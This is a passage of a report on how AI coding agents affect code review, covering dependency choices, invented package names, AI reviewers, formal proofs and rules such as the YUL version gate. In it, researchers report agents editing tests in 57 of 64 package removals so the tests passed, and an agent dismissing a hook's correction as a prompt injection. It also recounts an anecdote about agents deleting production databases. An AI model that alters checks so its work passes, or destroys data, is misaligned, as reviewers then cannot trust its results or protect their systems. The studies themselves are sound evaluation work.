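The answer would affect how much a team gains from asking its agents for less code. If volume or length causes most of the delay, cutting unnecessary lines and pull requests should speed up approval. In a crowded queue, even a small cut could help a lot. In the example where reviewers were 70% busy at the start, the team receives about 9.5 pull requests a day after adopting AI. Cutting that by a tenth, to 8.55, would reduce the average time to approval from two days to 0.7. If most of the delay comes from code that reviewers have to send back, a team would gain more from having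 authors test and correct their changes before submitting them, even if the tests added lines.

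## Which third-party packages AI agents add

A pull request's line count doesn't include the code in the packages it installs. One new entry in a project's manifest, the file that lists its packages, can bring in thousands of lines that no reviewer sees. Developers often complain that AI tools add packages too freely. Records of real pull requests only weakly support this complaint, although two studies of the same collection reached very different totals.

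### Two counts from one collection

Both studies used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. They drew on a subset of 33,596 pull requests from popular projects, which Kraishan also tracked for reverts. OpenAI Codex wrote about two thirds of them, so any average mostly describes Codex. All date from July 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) analysed 26,760 pull requests written by AI agents. They searched the added lines for new manifest entries and for imports, the statements that let a file use a library.

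| | TypeScript and JavaScript | Python | Go | C# | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 7,480 | 7,190 | 10,107 | 1,983 | 26,760 |
| Import any library | 40.0% | 37.8% | 12.6% | 45.5% | 29.5% |
| Add a new dependency | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| New dependencies in total | 95 | 1,237 | 203 | 593 | 2,128 |

An agent can import a library without adding a dependency if the project already has the package or the library comes with the language. Only 345 pull requests added dependencies, about six each on average. Twist and Zhang attribute much of the variety among these packages to a few pull requests that set up whole new projects. The new dependencies were mostly tools for testing and development, which usually don't run in the finished product.

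Twist and Zhang point out that agents often struggle to install packages and resolve version conflicts, so the 1.3% rate may reflect that difficulty rather than good judgement. They had no human pull requests for comparison, so we can't tell from their data whether the rate is low.

Agents seem to use third-party code less than models that answer one-off questions. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that 52% to 59% of the imports in Python code from six models were third-party. In the Python pull requests that Twist and Zhang studied, the share was about 36%. The tasks were different, though, and an agent editing an existing project has less reason to add a new package.

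*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 33,596 agent pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates. The additions number about 24,000, 11 times as many as Twist and Zhang found.

The two percentages are compatible because 1.3% is a share of pull requests and 45% is a share of dependency changes. If one pull request in a hundred adds nine packages and the other 99 remove or update 11 in total, then 1% of pull requests add a dependency, and 45% of the dependency changes (9 of 20) are additions.

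The gap between the totals is harder to explain. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems, which gave them 6,836 more pull requests than Twist and Zhang had. Those extra pull requests would account for the whole gap only if they added an average of 3.2 packages each, 40 times the rate that Twist and Zhang found in the others.

Differences in parsing and definitions probably matter more. A large project can have several manifests, so a parser that treats each one separately may count the same package several times. Twist and Zhang ignored lock files, which record the exact version of every package a project installs, including packages that other packages depend on. Singla and colleagues counted changes to manifests but don't say whether they included lock files. Including them would greatly increase the count.

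Twist and Zhang may also have missed some additions. In TypeScript and JavaScript, 2,847 pull requests imported a third-party package, but only nine added one to a manifest. Many of the others must have used packages already in the manifest, but nine out of 7,480 pull requests still seems very low for languages whose developers use so many small packages. If additions are that rare, the 100 sets of changes they checked by hand for each language may not have included any.

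### Why people changed more packages

Singla and colleagues also counted the dependency changes in 6,618 pull requests by people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Changes per pull request | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
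| Vulnerable versions that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

People changed six times as many dependencies per pull request as agents did, but they may not have been doing the same work. A developer might have an agent fix a small bug, then upgrade the project's packages without it. The work may also depend on how a team uses the agent. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign issues to Copilot, while developers call Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the tasks were similar, so they offer the human figures only as context. A few very large pull requests could also account for much of either average.

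When agents added or updated a package, they were 1.5 times as likely as people to choose a version with a vulnerability that was already public. In 87% of these cases, a fixed version was available when the agent opened the pull request. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to correct than people's, because more of them needed an upgrade to a new major version, which can break code that uses the package.

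People still introduced more vulnerable versions, about ten per 100 pull requests compared with about three for agents, because they changed many more packages. These counts are a better guide to the reviewer's workload than the rate per package, which better shows how well an agent chooses versions. Overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable versions than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. Much of that difference could come from people doing the security upgrades.

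Agents may choose old versions because those versions were in their training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 feature requests that did not mention a package, and ran each one three times. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it added the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

Whether the agents chose outdated versions depended heavily on the tools available. Neither agent chose one in any npm or Python run, where they mostly used commands that look up the latest release. Both chose outdated versions in all 30 runs with GitHub Actions, which automates building and testing. GitHub Actions has no command for looking up the latest release, so the agents typed version numbers from memory.

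An outdated version is more likely to have a published flaw, but it isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the latest release can also be dangerous, as with keyv. The agents sometimes chose an outdated version deliberately to stay compatible with older software. A tool that blocks outdated versions can correct most cases where an agent picks one.

### Package names that don't exist

Sometimes a model recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices this can register the name and upload malware, a trick called slopsquatting. In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published a test of 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

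Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package. Commercial models had improved little on the 2025 average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned, a much lower rate than that of earlier open models.

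These rates are easy to overstate. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, "import yaml" imports the package PyYAML. Churilov at first counted some such imports as invented packages, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Attackers appear to have registered few of the invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, people had registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. If 3% of 100,000 answers each contained one invented name, and each name had a 1.1% chance of being registered, about 33 answers would name a registered package, and most of those packages might be harmless.

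Attackers can choose package names that models repeatedly invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several AI companies. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

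Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. An agent that tries to install a missing package will get an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation will succeed. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist and not to look it up, and it tried to add the package. This shows that an agent can make this mistake when instructed to, but not how often agents make it in ordinary work.

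### When agents write the function themselves

An agent can also avoid adding a package by writing its own version of the function. Whether this is better depends on the function, but it always makes the project responsible for auditing the code. Neither study of pull requests can show whether an agent that added no package had written a replacement.

Controlled tests show that agents sometimes do this. Sharma and colleagues based their tasks on the most popular packages in each ecosystem, yet Opus 5.5 added no package in 34 of 180 runs. Those 34 included 21 of the 30 runs for npm, where many of the most popular packages are small helpers that are easy to replace.

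Newer models seem to write their own code more often. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, gave Claude models requests such as "add caching" in four new projects. (A cache keeps recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again.) Custom code made up 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices and 21.4% of Claude Fable 5's. For caching, the share rose from zero to 57%.

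Amplifying sells benchmarks to companies that make developer tools. Many of the alternatives were online services rather than packages, and custom code can also use packages. An earlier edition, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), counted login systems as custom even though they used two third-party Python libraries. Ong and Vikati also checked 50 of the custom choices by hand and found that about 80% were genuinely custom.

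An agent can reasonably write its own simple cache, but writing its own login system is much riskier. In one project, Fable 5 wrote login code that ran in the user's browser because only the developer could create an account with the service it would otherwise have used. Users can change code in their own browsers, so this login can't protect data on a server. A reviewer would have to notice the problem before anyone relied on the login.

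Agents also rewrite functions that their own project already has. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 chains of five tasks, each chain building on one of five real Python libraries. By the last task, agents had largely rewritten the logic of at least one existing function, instead of calling it, in an average of 50.8% of the chains. The agents had nearly always read the functions they had written earlier, so they weren't failing to find them.

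When Ma and colleagues gave one model a short list of existing functions and encouraged it to reuse them, it called 68% of the functions it had written itself and should have reused, compared with 30% without the list. Giving it the full source code instead made no difference. The encouragement may account for part of the gain, since the model received no such encouragement with the source code.

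### Telling an agent to remove packages

In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) had an agent write local replacements for nine JavaScript packages, each in 20 projects. The projects then passed 99.8% of the checks they had passed before. That figure overstates the method's safety, because many checks may never use the package. At least one check failed in 14 of the 180 cases, or 8%. One replacement, for example, mishandled the rules for comparing pre-release version numbers.

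The replacements offered an average of 5.6 functions or other items for the rest of the program to use, compared with 82.1 for the packages. However, someone would still have to watch for fixes to the original packages and decide whether they applied to the replacements.

Singla and Davis also needed to convert mathematical formulas for Microsoft Office, and had Claude write a converter instead of adding a package. Producing the 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests took an hour, but reading all of it at 200 lines an hour would take 14.5 hours and cost $1,450. That might still be worthwhile, since the alternatives brought licensing concerns and more software to vet and run.

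In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used AI to build 44 Python modules that need only the standard library, most of them replacements for popular packages. Using the modules in place of those packages removes 88 transitive packages, maintained by 128 accounts. The AI needed one or two attempts to build simple modules, which were usually under 200 lines. Modules over 800 lines needed a developer to guide the design first, and each would take more than four hours to read.

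An agent that removes a package doesn't always write a replacement. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) told GPT-5.4 to remove the dependencies of Flask, a Python web framework, and examined 52 direct removals.

| What the agent did | Removals |
|---|---|
| Removed or simplified the feature or tool that needed the package | 17 |
| Copied the package's source code into the project | 13 |
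| Wrote a replacement, with or without the standard library's help | 13 |
| Changed settings or combined several methods | 9 |

Copying the source code shortens the list of dependencies but leaves just as much code to audit. The agent had also left 27 packages in place because it saw no safe way to remove them, but it removed them all after a researcher told it once to do so. The tests passed after each removal, but the agent had added or changed tests in 57 of 64 removals, so this was weak evidence that Flask still worked as before.

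Singla and colleagues have proposed a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, to test how well agents choose when to add a package. In some tasks, the project would already have a suitable package, and the agent would lose points for adding another or writing its own version. In others, the agent should use the standard library, add an approved package or choose a safe version. For example, an agent asked to verify a digital signature would pass if it used an approved cryptography package and fail if it wrote the check by hand. Paired tasks would differ only in whether the project already had the package, to show whether that changes the agent's choice.

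DepDec-Bench is only a design so far, with no results for any agent. Its planned scores leave out how many lines an agent writes to avoid a package and how long people take to review those lines, so it wouldn't measure all the work that avoiding a package creates.

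## Automated review, tests and proofs as substitutes for reading

AI tools can both write and check code. At the rates used so far, paying a person to read code costs 50 cents a line, so 1,000 unneeded lines cost $500. An AI model can read the same lines for a few cents. If machines did all the checking, extra lines would add little to the cost of reading, and simplicity would have to save money in some other way, such as by helping the machines find more faults.

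### AI review and the length of a change

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five AI models review 150 code changes. A review cost one cent on average with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.3 cents with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At $100 an hour, one cent pays for about a third of a second of a human reviewer's time.

Kumar and colleagues scored the models on F1, which combines precision (few false alarms) and recall (few missed faults):

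F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect reviewer scores 1. Haiku had the best overall score, and its results varied enormously with the length of the change.

| Lines in the change | Changes tested | Haiku's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

Length probably explains much less of this than it appears to in the table. Kumar and colleagues made 100 of the changes by planting a known fault in a code template, and none of these was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 were real bug fixes from projects such as React and Flask, and all but two were over 50 lines. The table therefore mostly compares planted faults with real ones. Among the longer, real changes, F1 fell only from 0.070 to 0.043, and the last group had 14 changes.

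The scores on real changes may also be too low. The answer key treated any code that a fix changed as the location of a fault, although some of those edits were only reformatting. A model may have lost marks for reading a sound fix and finding nothing wrong. Haiku found 41% of the problems on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had chosen the 136 comments a good reviewer should make. Some of the paper's other figures look unreliable. For example, combining two models' reports supposedly lowered recall, which should be impossible. One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which makes AI review software.

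Other benchmarks also show that AI reviewers miss a lot. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests models on reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions, and the best F1 was just above 0.55.

AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. On the benchmark with 136 comments, 116 of Haiku's 172 reports were wrong. If a person takes five minutes to check each report, checking costs about $29 per pull request, thousands of times the cost of running the model.

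When an AI reviews the code, shortening it therefore saves less on reading, but may still help the reviewer catch more faults. Cutting a change from 1,000 lines to 600 saves $200 of human reading and only a cent or two of AI reading. If the change contains one fault on average, which costs $2,000 if missed, and an AI reviewer catches 40% of faults in the long version and 50% in the short one, the shorter version also saves $200 in expected harm. These detection rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require planting the same faults in changes of different lengths. Human reviewers pay less attention to each part of a large change, according to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of 330,000 pull requests, although they let through fewer faults in changes of about ten files than in very small ones.

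### How much people still review

AI review is already routine. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's report that its Copilot reviewer has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

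| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it | 82% |
| A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags | 74% |
| They understand the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail | 58% |
| They mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |
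| Their organisation tracks faults that get past review | 22% |

The first two answers add up to more than 100%, so at least 29% of respondents must work in places that do both. Many teams seem to use AI review in addition to human review. But "manual review" can mean much less than reading every line, as the 58% and 11% figures show. If only 22% of organisations track the faults that escape, most can't tell whether AI review has made their software safer.

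An agent that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes. Using a different model as the reviewer only partly solves this, because models tend to miss the same things. In Kumar and colleagues' test, all five models found something in 55 of the 150 changes, and none found anything in 19.

Some companies have people read only the risky changes. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill thinks changes to payments, permissions, databases or shared interfaces should go to an engineer responsible for that area. Osmani likewise thinks the amount of review should depend on what happens if the code breaks. This approach works best when sensitive code, such as permission checks, is in one module, because then fewer changes are risky.

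### Agents that build on agents' code

Even if nobody reads the code, the next agent has to work with it. Badly structured code could then cost money through failed changes instead of slow reviews. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with a method they call CodeThread, which turns an ordinary coding task into two steps:

1. The researchers take a real project and delete the insides of the functions that the task involves, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent fills them in again from a written description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already complete the original task.
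2. The agent then attempts the original task twice, once starting from its own functions and once from the human originals.

The project, the second task and its tests are the same both times, so only the author of the inherited functions differs. Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

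The table shows the percentage of second tasks completed on human code and on agent code, in that order. It covers the 406 tasks on which all four models completed the first step. The last row pools the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
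| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |
| All 406 tasks | 53.2 → 47.0 | 46.1 → 46.1 | 52.2 → 42.6 | 53.4 → 47.3 |

The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks that involve more files. Across all tasks, GLM lost 9.6 points, Claude and MiniMax lost about six each, and GPT-5 lost none. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

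Chance plays a large part in these results, because each agent made only one attempt from each starting point. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one built on agent code 36% of the time. The comparison may also slightly favour human code, because the tests for the second task came from the same project as the human functions. An agent's version could handle an error in a different but reasonable way and fail a test written for the original behaviour.

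### Why the agents did worse

Patel and colleagues then took the 405 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded and used logistic regression to test how differences between the two versions predicted which attempt it was. An odds ratio above 1 means that the attempt built on human code was more likely to be the one that succeeded.

| Difference between the agent and human versions | Odds ratio | 95% range |
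|---|---|---|
| Inherited code: cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Inherited code: cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Inherited code: Halstead volume (based on operators and values) | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Inherited code: lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Inherited code: different input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Second change: extra lines | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |

A difference in how the inherited code handled bad input or errors predicted which attempt would fail, but none of the standard measures of its size or complexity did. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version fills in an empty value and continues. Both versions pass the existing tests, but code that someone adds later may depend on the error.

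This explains only some of the failures. Patel and colleagues had an AI model examine 262 cases in which the agent's functions differed from the human ones and only the attempt built on agent code failed. The second change left the difference untouched in 86% of these cases, but the model traced the failed test to that difference in only 54 (21%). The causes of most of the other failures are unknown.

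These results give a team little reason to expect agents to do better with code just because it is shorter, but the ranges are wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible. The versions also differed in only three or four functions per task on average, so the study provides little evidence about large programs compared with small ones.

A rule to write less code could also make input handling better or worse. It might discourage the unrequested checks and fallbacks that Zhu and colleagues found in most of the largest AI repairs. But Patel and colleagues also counted cases where the agent left out a check that the human version had, and an agent told to be brief might do that more often. It would be more useful to tell the agent not to change how a function responds to bad input, however many lines that takes.

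The last row of the table offers some support for keeping changes small. In the second step, an agent was more likely to fail on its own code when it wrote more lines there than it did on human code. The extra lines may have caused the failures, or the agent may have written more because it was already struggling.

### A change too large to read

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read it, or two and a half working years, at a cost of about $505,000. The entire translation, including the AI review, cost about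 $165,000 at list prices. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.)

Several kinds of check took the place of a complete reading:

- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes that Zig's allows. At one stage the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix.
- **AI reviewers.** At least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to look for ways it could be wrong. In one case they caught code that freed a block of memory while another library was still using it. The code had compiled without errors.
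- **Tests.** Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which checked nearly 1.4 million individual results. Sumner merged the change once the tests passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.
- **Partial reading.** Sumner compared many of the old and new files side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

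Eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 faults the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line carried out a step and checked that it had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version users get, so automatic page updates broke for some users but still worked in the developers' version. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit.

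After the merge, Sumner's team added 11 rounds of AI security review. They also began round-the-clock fuzzing of the code that reads files and scripts. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 more fixes.

Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because it had a working original and a very large set of tests. A new feature usually has neither. If an agent misunderstands the request and writes both the feature and its tests, the tests may contain the same mistake and pass anyway.

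The project also became safer without making the code smaller. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that it fixes. He credits much of the improvement to Rust, which cleans up memory automatically. He kept the old architecture, though, so that people who knew the Zig code could find their way around the new version.

### What tests can't show

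A test shows that a program gave the right result in one situation. The file-opening function from earlier depends on four yes-or-no facts, which makes 16 combinations. The three-line version with the misplaced bracket gives the wrong answer in six of them, all involving a suspended user and a file that is public or open to the user's group. A developer who tested a suspended user only with a private file that their groups couldn't read would see the right answer and miss the fault.

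With 16 combinations, a team can test them all. But each extra condition can double the combinations, as with McCabe's 25 "if" statements, so limiting the number of conditions still matters when machines run the tests.

Automated tools also need a way to recognise a wrong result. A crash is easy to detect in any program, but nothing crashes if the file-opening function lets in a suspended user. A tool can detect that fault only if someone has given it the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks a program's often unwritten rules. It compares four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

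### The price of a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Software called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

Until recently, few projects could afford formal verification. Verifying the seL4 microkernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 2,000 hours a year and $100 an hour, that labor would cost $4 million, compared with $4,350 to read the C code once.

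Such costs made simplicity extremely valuable. Matichuk and colleagues (2015) studied proofs from seL4 and two other large projects and found that a proof's length tended to grow with the square of the size of the statement it proved:

proof length ≈ k × (size of statement)²

Proof length grows roughly with the square of statement length, so doubling the statement makes the proof about four times as long. Splitting a statement into two independent halves cuts the total proof length by half, since 2 × (½)² = ½. The saving shrinks or disappears if the halves depend on each other, because a proof about one must then also deal with the other. A design with independent parts can therefore save a great deal of proof work, even though splitting code doesn't reduce the amount to read.

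AI has made it easier to prove properties of software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. The project turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test tries millions of inputs to look for a crash, while the proofs rule out a crash for every input within set limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and that they show the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

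OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. By OpenNET's figures, each instruction took about 33 lines of proof, while seL4 needed 23 for each line of C. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the new proofs are probably longer for the same amount of program. They are cheaper because Claude wrote them and a proof checker checked them. OpenNET also reports that during this work Claude found and fixed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat.

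Anthropic's project proved properties of the compiled program, which is the form the computer runs. As Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, this removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip's team has proved the behaviour of a complete program for x86 processors, which are more common than the RISC-V design used in Anthropic's project but harder to describe mathematically.

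Size still matters somewhat. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for proof. That limit is more than 20 times the size of seL4, and most modules a team might want to trim are far below it.

### Why people still have to read the specification

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. The faulty version of the file-opening function never crashes, so it could be proved crash-free and still let suspended users open public files. Someone would have to add a rule to the specification, such as "for every user and every file, if the user is suspended, the answer is no."

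Specifications can also contain mistakes. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect the omission, because it has no information about what the author wanted.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that mistakes in the proof don't matter because the proof checker, itself a small, verified program, will reject them. Anderson's panel wanted something similar in 1972, a mechanism small enough to check completely. In Kleppmann's proposal, the small part is the proof checker, and the program can be as large as the AI can handle.

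People who do this work say that the specification has become the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells help with those decisions. At Axiom, a cryptography company where AI agents write proofs, people review the specification and the translation of the code into mathematical form, but not the proofs.

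Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can still require someone to audit a thousand lines of formal statements. At 200 lines an hour, the audit would take five hours and cost $500, though dense mathematical statements probably take longer to read than ordinary code. Even so, Succinct found this much easier than checking every argument in the protocol's paper by hand. Its team sped up the audit by having Claude put the formal statements beside their English versions.

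When code has a proof, how much a person has to read depends on the length of the specification. A sorting function's specification needs two short rules whether the code is ten lines long or a thousand, so shortening the code doesn't reduce the reading. The three-line file-opening function, by contrast, does little more than state a business rule, so its specification would be about as long as the code. To make the function easier to check, a team would have to simplify the rule, for example by dropping the exception for administrators.

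In some cases a tool can write the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that does this for translating code between two proof languages. It works out from the original code what any correct translation must do, so people don't have to write more specifications as the code grows. The same approach could work for a project like Bun, where the old program defines the right behaviour. But a specification based on old code will also require the new code to copy its faults. Bun's agents copied an off-by-one error from the Zig version, and it was found only when the new version crashed.

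## Rules that keep AI-written code small, and what they achieve

Tests, AI reviewers and proofs check what a program does, so code can pass all of them and still be much longer and more tangled than it needs to be. A team that wants small, simple code from its agents has to set a rule requiring it. The rule can be an instruction to the model, an automatic check that every change must pass, or an architectural limit on which parts of the program may use which others and what each part can access while it runs.

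| Type of rule | What a tool checks | What happens on failure | How an agent can comply without simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing | Nothing, unless a reviewer notices | Save lines by leaving out useful checks |
| Gate on a change | Lines, complexity or packages | The tool rejects the change and the agent tries again | Split functions, cram lines, copy a package's source code into the project |
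| Limit on the architecture | Links between modules, or access at run time | The build fails, or the system refuses access | Move tangled code to a place the limit doesn't cover |

### Instructions to the model

Instructions take almost no effort to write, and they can work. In the tests described earlier, requests to preserve existing code cut over-editing by a third. But an agent can ignore an instruction without consequence. Gavriel Cohen, who created an AI assistant called NanoClaw, joked to Software Engineering Daily (2026) about project files with warnings to agents against ever deleting the production database. He said such a warning means that an agent has already deleted one and, because it still can, will do it again.

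The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes sample instructions that tell AI code assistants to use popular, trusted libraries for common tasks, to avoid obscure packages when a standard library or well-known package will do, and to use established libraries for cryptography (OpenSSF, 2025). Most of the other instructions would make code longer, because they call for error handling, logging, tests of security-critical functions, and checks on every function's inputs. Putting these safeguards ahead of brevity may well be right, since reviewers often overlook missing input checks.

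OpenSSF bases its advice on expert opinion and published recommendations, and it asks readers for feedback from their own experiments. It warns against pasting in instructions that don't apply to a project, because the assistant may then write extra or even incorrect code to prevent attacks that can't happen. A long security prompt can therefore cause some of the excess code a team is trying to avoid.

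Long instructions have other problems. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI first put all its guidance for agents in one big file. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code, and its rules soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and turned the most important rules into automatic checks.

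### A gate on package versions

OpenSSF instructs assistants to prefer the latest stable release of a package. YUL, a tool that Sharma and colleagues built, enforces this preference with a hook, a command that the coding agent's software runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. When an agent tries to edit a manifest or install a specific version of a package, YUL looks up the package in its registry. It blocks versions older than the latest release, version ranges that exclude the latest release, and packages that don't exist. The agent then gets a message such as "numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4" and tries again.

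Sharma and colleagues also ran their 60 feature requests with YUL installed. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Without YUL: chose an outdated version | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| With YUL: first tried an outdated version | 42 of 144 (29%) | 54 of 148 (36%) |
| Corrected after YUL's message | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
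| With YUL: still outdated at the end | 3 of 144 (2%) | 2 of 148 (1%) |

With YUL, each agent made 29 outdated first attempts in GitHub Actions. In the other ecosystems, YUL corrected 10 of Opus's 13 outdated first attempts and all 25 of DeepSeek's.

Two of Opus's three failures involved a section of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read, and in the third Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. In DeepSeek's two failures, YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, so DeepSeek decided that the releases didn't exist and that the message was a prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in data that the model reads. Opus never raised this suspicion. Claude Code instructs its models to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, while DeepSeek's software passed on YUL's message without identifying its source.

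Sharma and colleagues call OpenSSF's instruction weak because an agent may ignore it, but they compared YUL only with having no rule, so their results don't show how much a gate adds to a well-written prompt.

An agent can also satisfy YUL without installing the latest release, because YUL accepts an open-ended range such as "pandas>=2" and a lock file may still keep the project on an older version. YUL doesn't limit the number of packages either.

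### When the latest version is the wrong one

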